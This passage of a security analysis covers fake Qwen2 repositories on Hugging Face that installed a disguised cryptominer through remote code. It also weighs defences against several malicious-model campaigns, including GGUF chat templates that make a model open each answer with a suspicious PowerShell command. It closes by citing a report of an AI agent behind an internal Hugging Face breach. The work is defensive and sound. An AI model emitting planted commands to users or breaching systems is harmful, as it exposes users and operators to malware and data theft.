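*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises Pluto Security's October report on 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a family of open-weight models, and targeted people who run models on their own GPU servers. The most downloaded one contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner and disguised it as a Linux system process. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

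The attack relied on users turning on `trust_remote_code` for an unknown publisher and exploited no software flaw. Scanners from Protect AI and JFrog, both of which Hugging Face uses, missed the scripts because they searched for known malware and dangerous file formats. After Hugging Face removed the first group of accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days. A later version included a script that could escape from a container and take over the host.

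The most popular model had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. The attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000, which suggests that far fewer machines mined, or that few mined for long. Pluto Security also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator noticed. Of the three reports, only this one has evidence that the malware ran on someone else's servers.

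### Which defences would have helped

The table shows what each defence would have done on an inference server that loaded one of these models. The entries are inferences from how the attacks worked, since nobody tested the defences against them. "Approved signers" means that the server loads only models signed by publishers on the operator's list, which includes none of these attackers. The pinned hash is the hash of the first version the attacker uploaded.

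| Incident | Approved signers | Pinned hash | Ban on remote code | Read-only mount | Sandbox without network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k's GGUF models | Blocks them | Keeps out the later template, but not the hidden program | No effect | No effect | Doesn't stop the command from reaching users |
| timdedid's GGUF models | Blocks them | Probably no effect | No effect | No effect | Helps only if the agent's tools run inside it |
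| Credential stealers | Blocks them | No effect | Stops the scripts, but not the pickle files or the template | No effect | Stops the stolen data from leaving, though the code still runs |
| Fake Qwen2 models | Blocks them | No effect | Stops the attack | No effect on the miner | Cuts off mining and remote access, unless the code escapes |

A list of approved signers would have blocked all of these models. The list matters more than the signature because Mir2k could have used its own account to validly sign both models, including their malicious templates.

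An operator who wants to use unsigned models has to approve them some other way. Six of the 18 practitioners described a workable method for software, in which their teams check an outside component and then sign it themselves. For a GGUF model, the check should include any data after the last tensor as well as the template, since a reviewer who read only the template on 24 November would have approved Mir2k's models.

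The value of a pinned hash depends on when the operator pinned it. Suppose three operators wanted the same Mir2k model. The one who pinned its hash on 24 November kept the clean template, because the template is part of the GGUF file. The hidden program stayed on the disk, but users saw no instruction to start it. The operator who pinned the hash on 27 November kept the malicious template, which passed every later check. The third requested the model by name and got the malicious template at the first download after the change.

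A pinned hash catches later changes to a model, but not malicious code that was already there when the hash was recorded. The credential stealers and the fake Qwen2 models were malicious from the start, so pinning them would not have detected the malware.

Blocking the execution of code from model repositories takes one setting, which is the default in transformers. It would have stopped the fake Qwen2 models and the main route of the credential stealers, but it doesn't protect against malicious chat templates. ThreatRoundup recommends that operators supply a template they have reviewed instead of using the one in the file, which would have stopped both GGUF campaigns.

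Mir2k's attack would probably have failed on a shared server. The PowerShell command looked for the model file on the user's own computer, and people who use a model through a server normally have no copy there. Operators still have good reason to avoid a model that begins every answer with a suspicious command.

A sandbox without a network connection would have limited the damage from both campaigns that used Python scripts. A rule that allowed connections only to Hugging Face would still have let the credential stealers send out the stolen passwords. ThreatRoundup suggests letting servers download from the hub but blocking requests that write to it. A proxy would have to decrypt the traffic to distinguish downloads from writes, so a separate download job is simpler. The version of the fake Qwen2 model that could escape a container would also have required a stronger barrier, such as gVisor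 or Kata.

A read-only mount would have made almost no difference to the attacks in the table, since they all came in with the model itself. It could still be useful, because security companies scan public hubs and can't see whether someone has edited a model in a company's private storage. The table also includes no attack on a trusted publisher's files. Hugging Face's break-in of July 2026 could have led to one, but the company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).
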